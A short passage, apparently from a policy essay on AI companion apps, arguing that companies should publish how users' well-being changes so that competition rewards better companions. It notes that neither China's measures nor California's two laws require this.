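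Customers also cannot see the difference when a company builds a better companion. A rival can claim to care about well-being too, and may have higher ratings. If companies had to publish how users' well-being changed, including that of users who left, buyers could compare them and competition might start to reward better companions. Neither China's measures nor California's two laws require companies to publish this.
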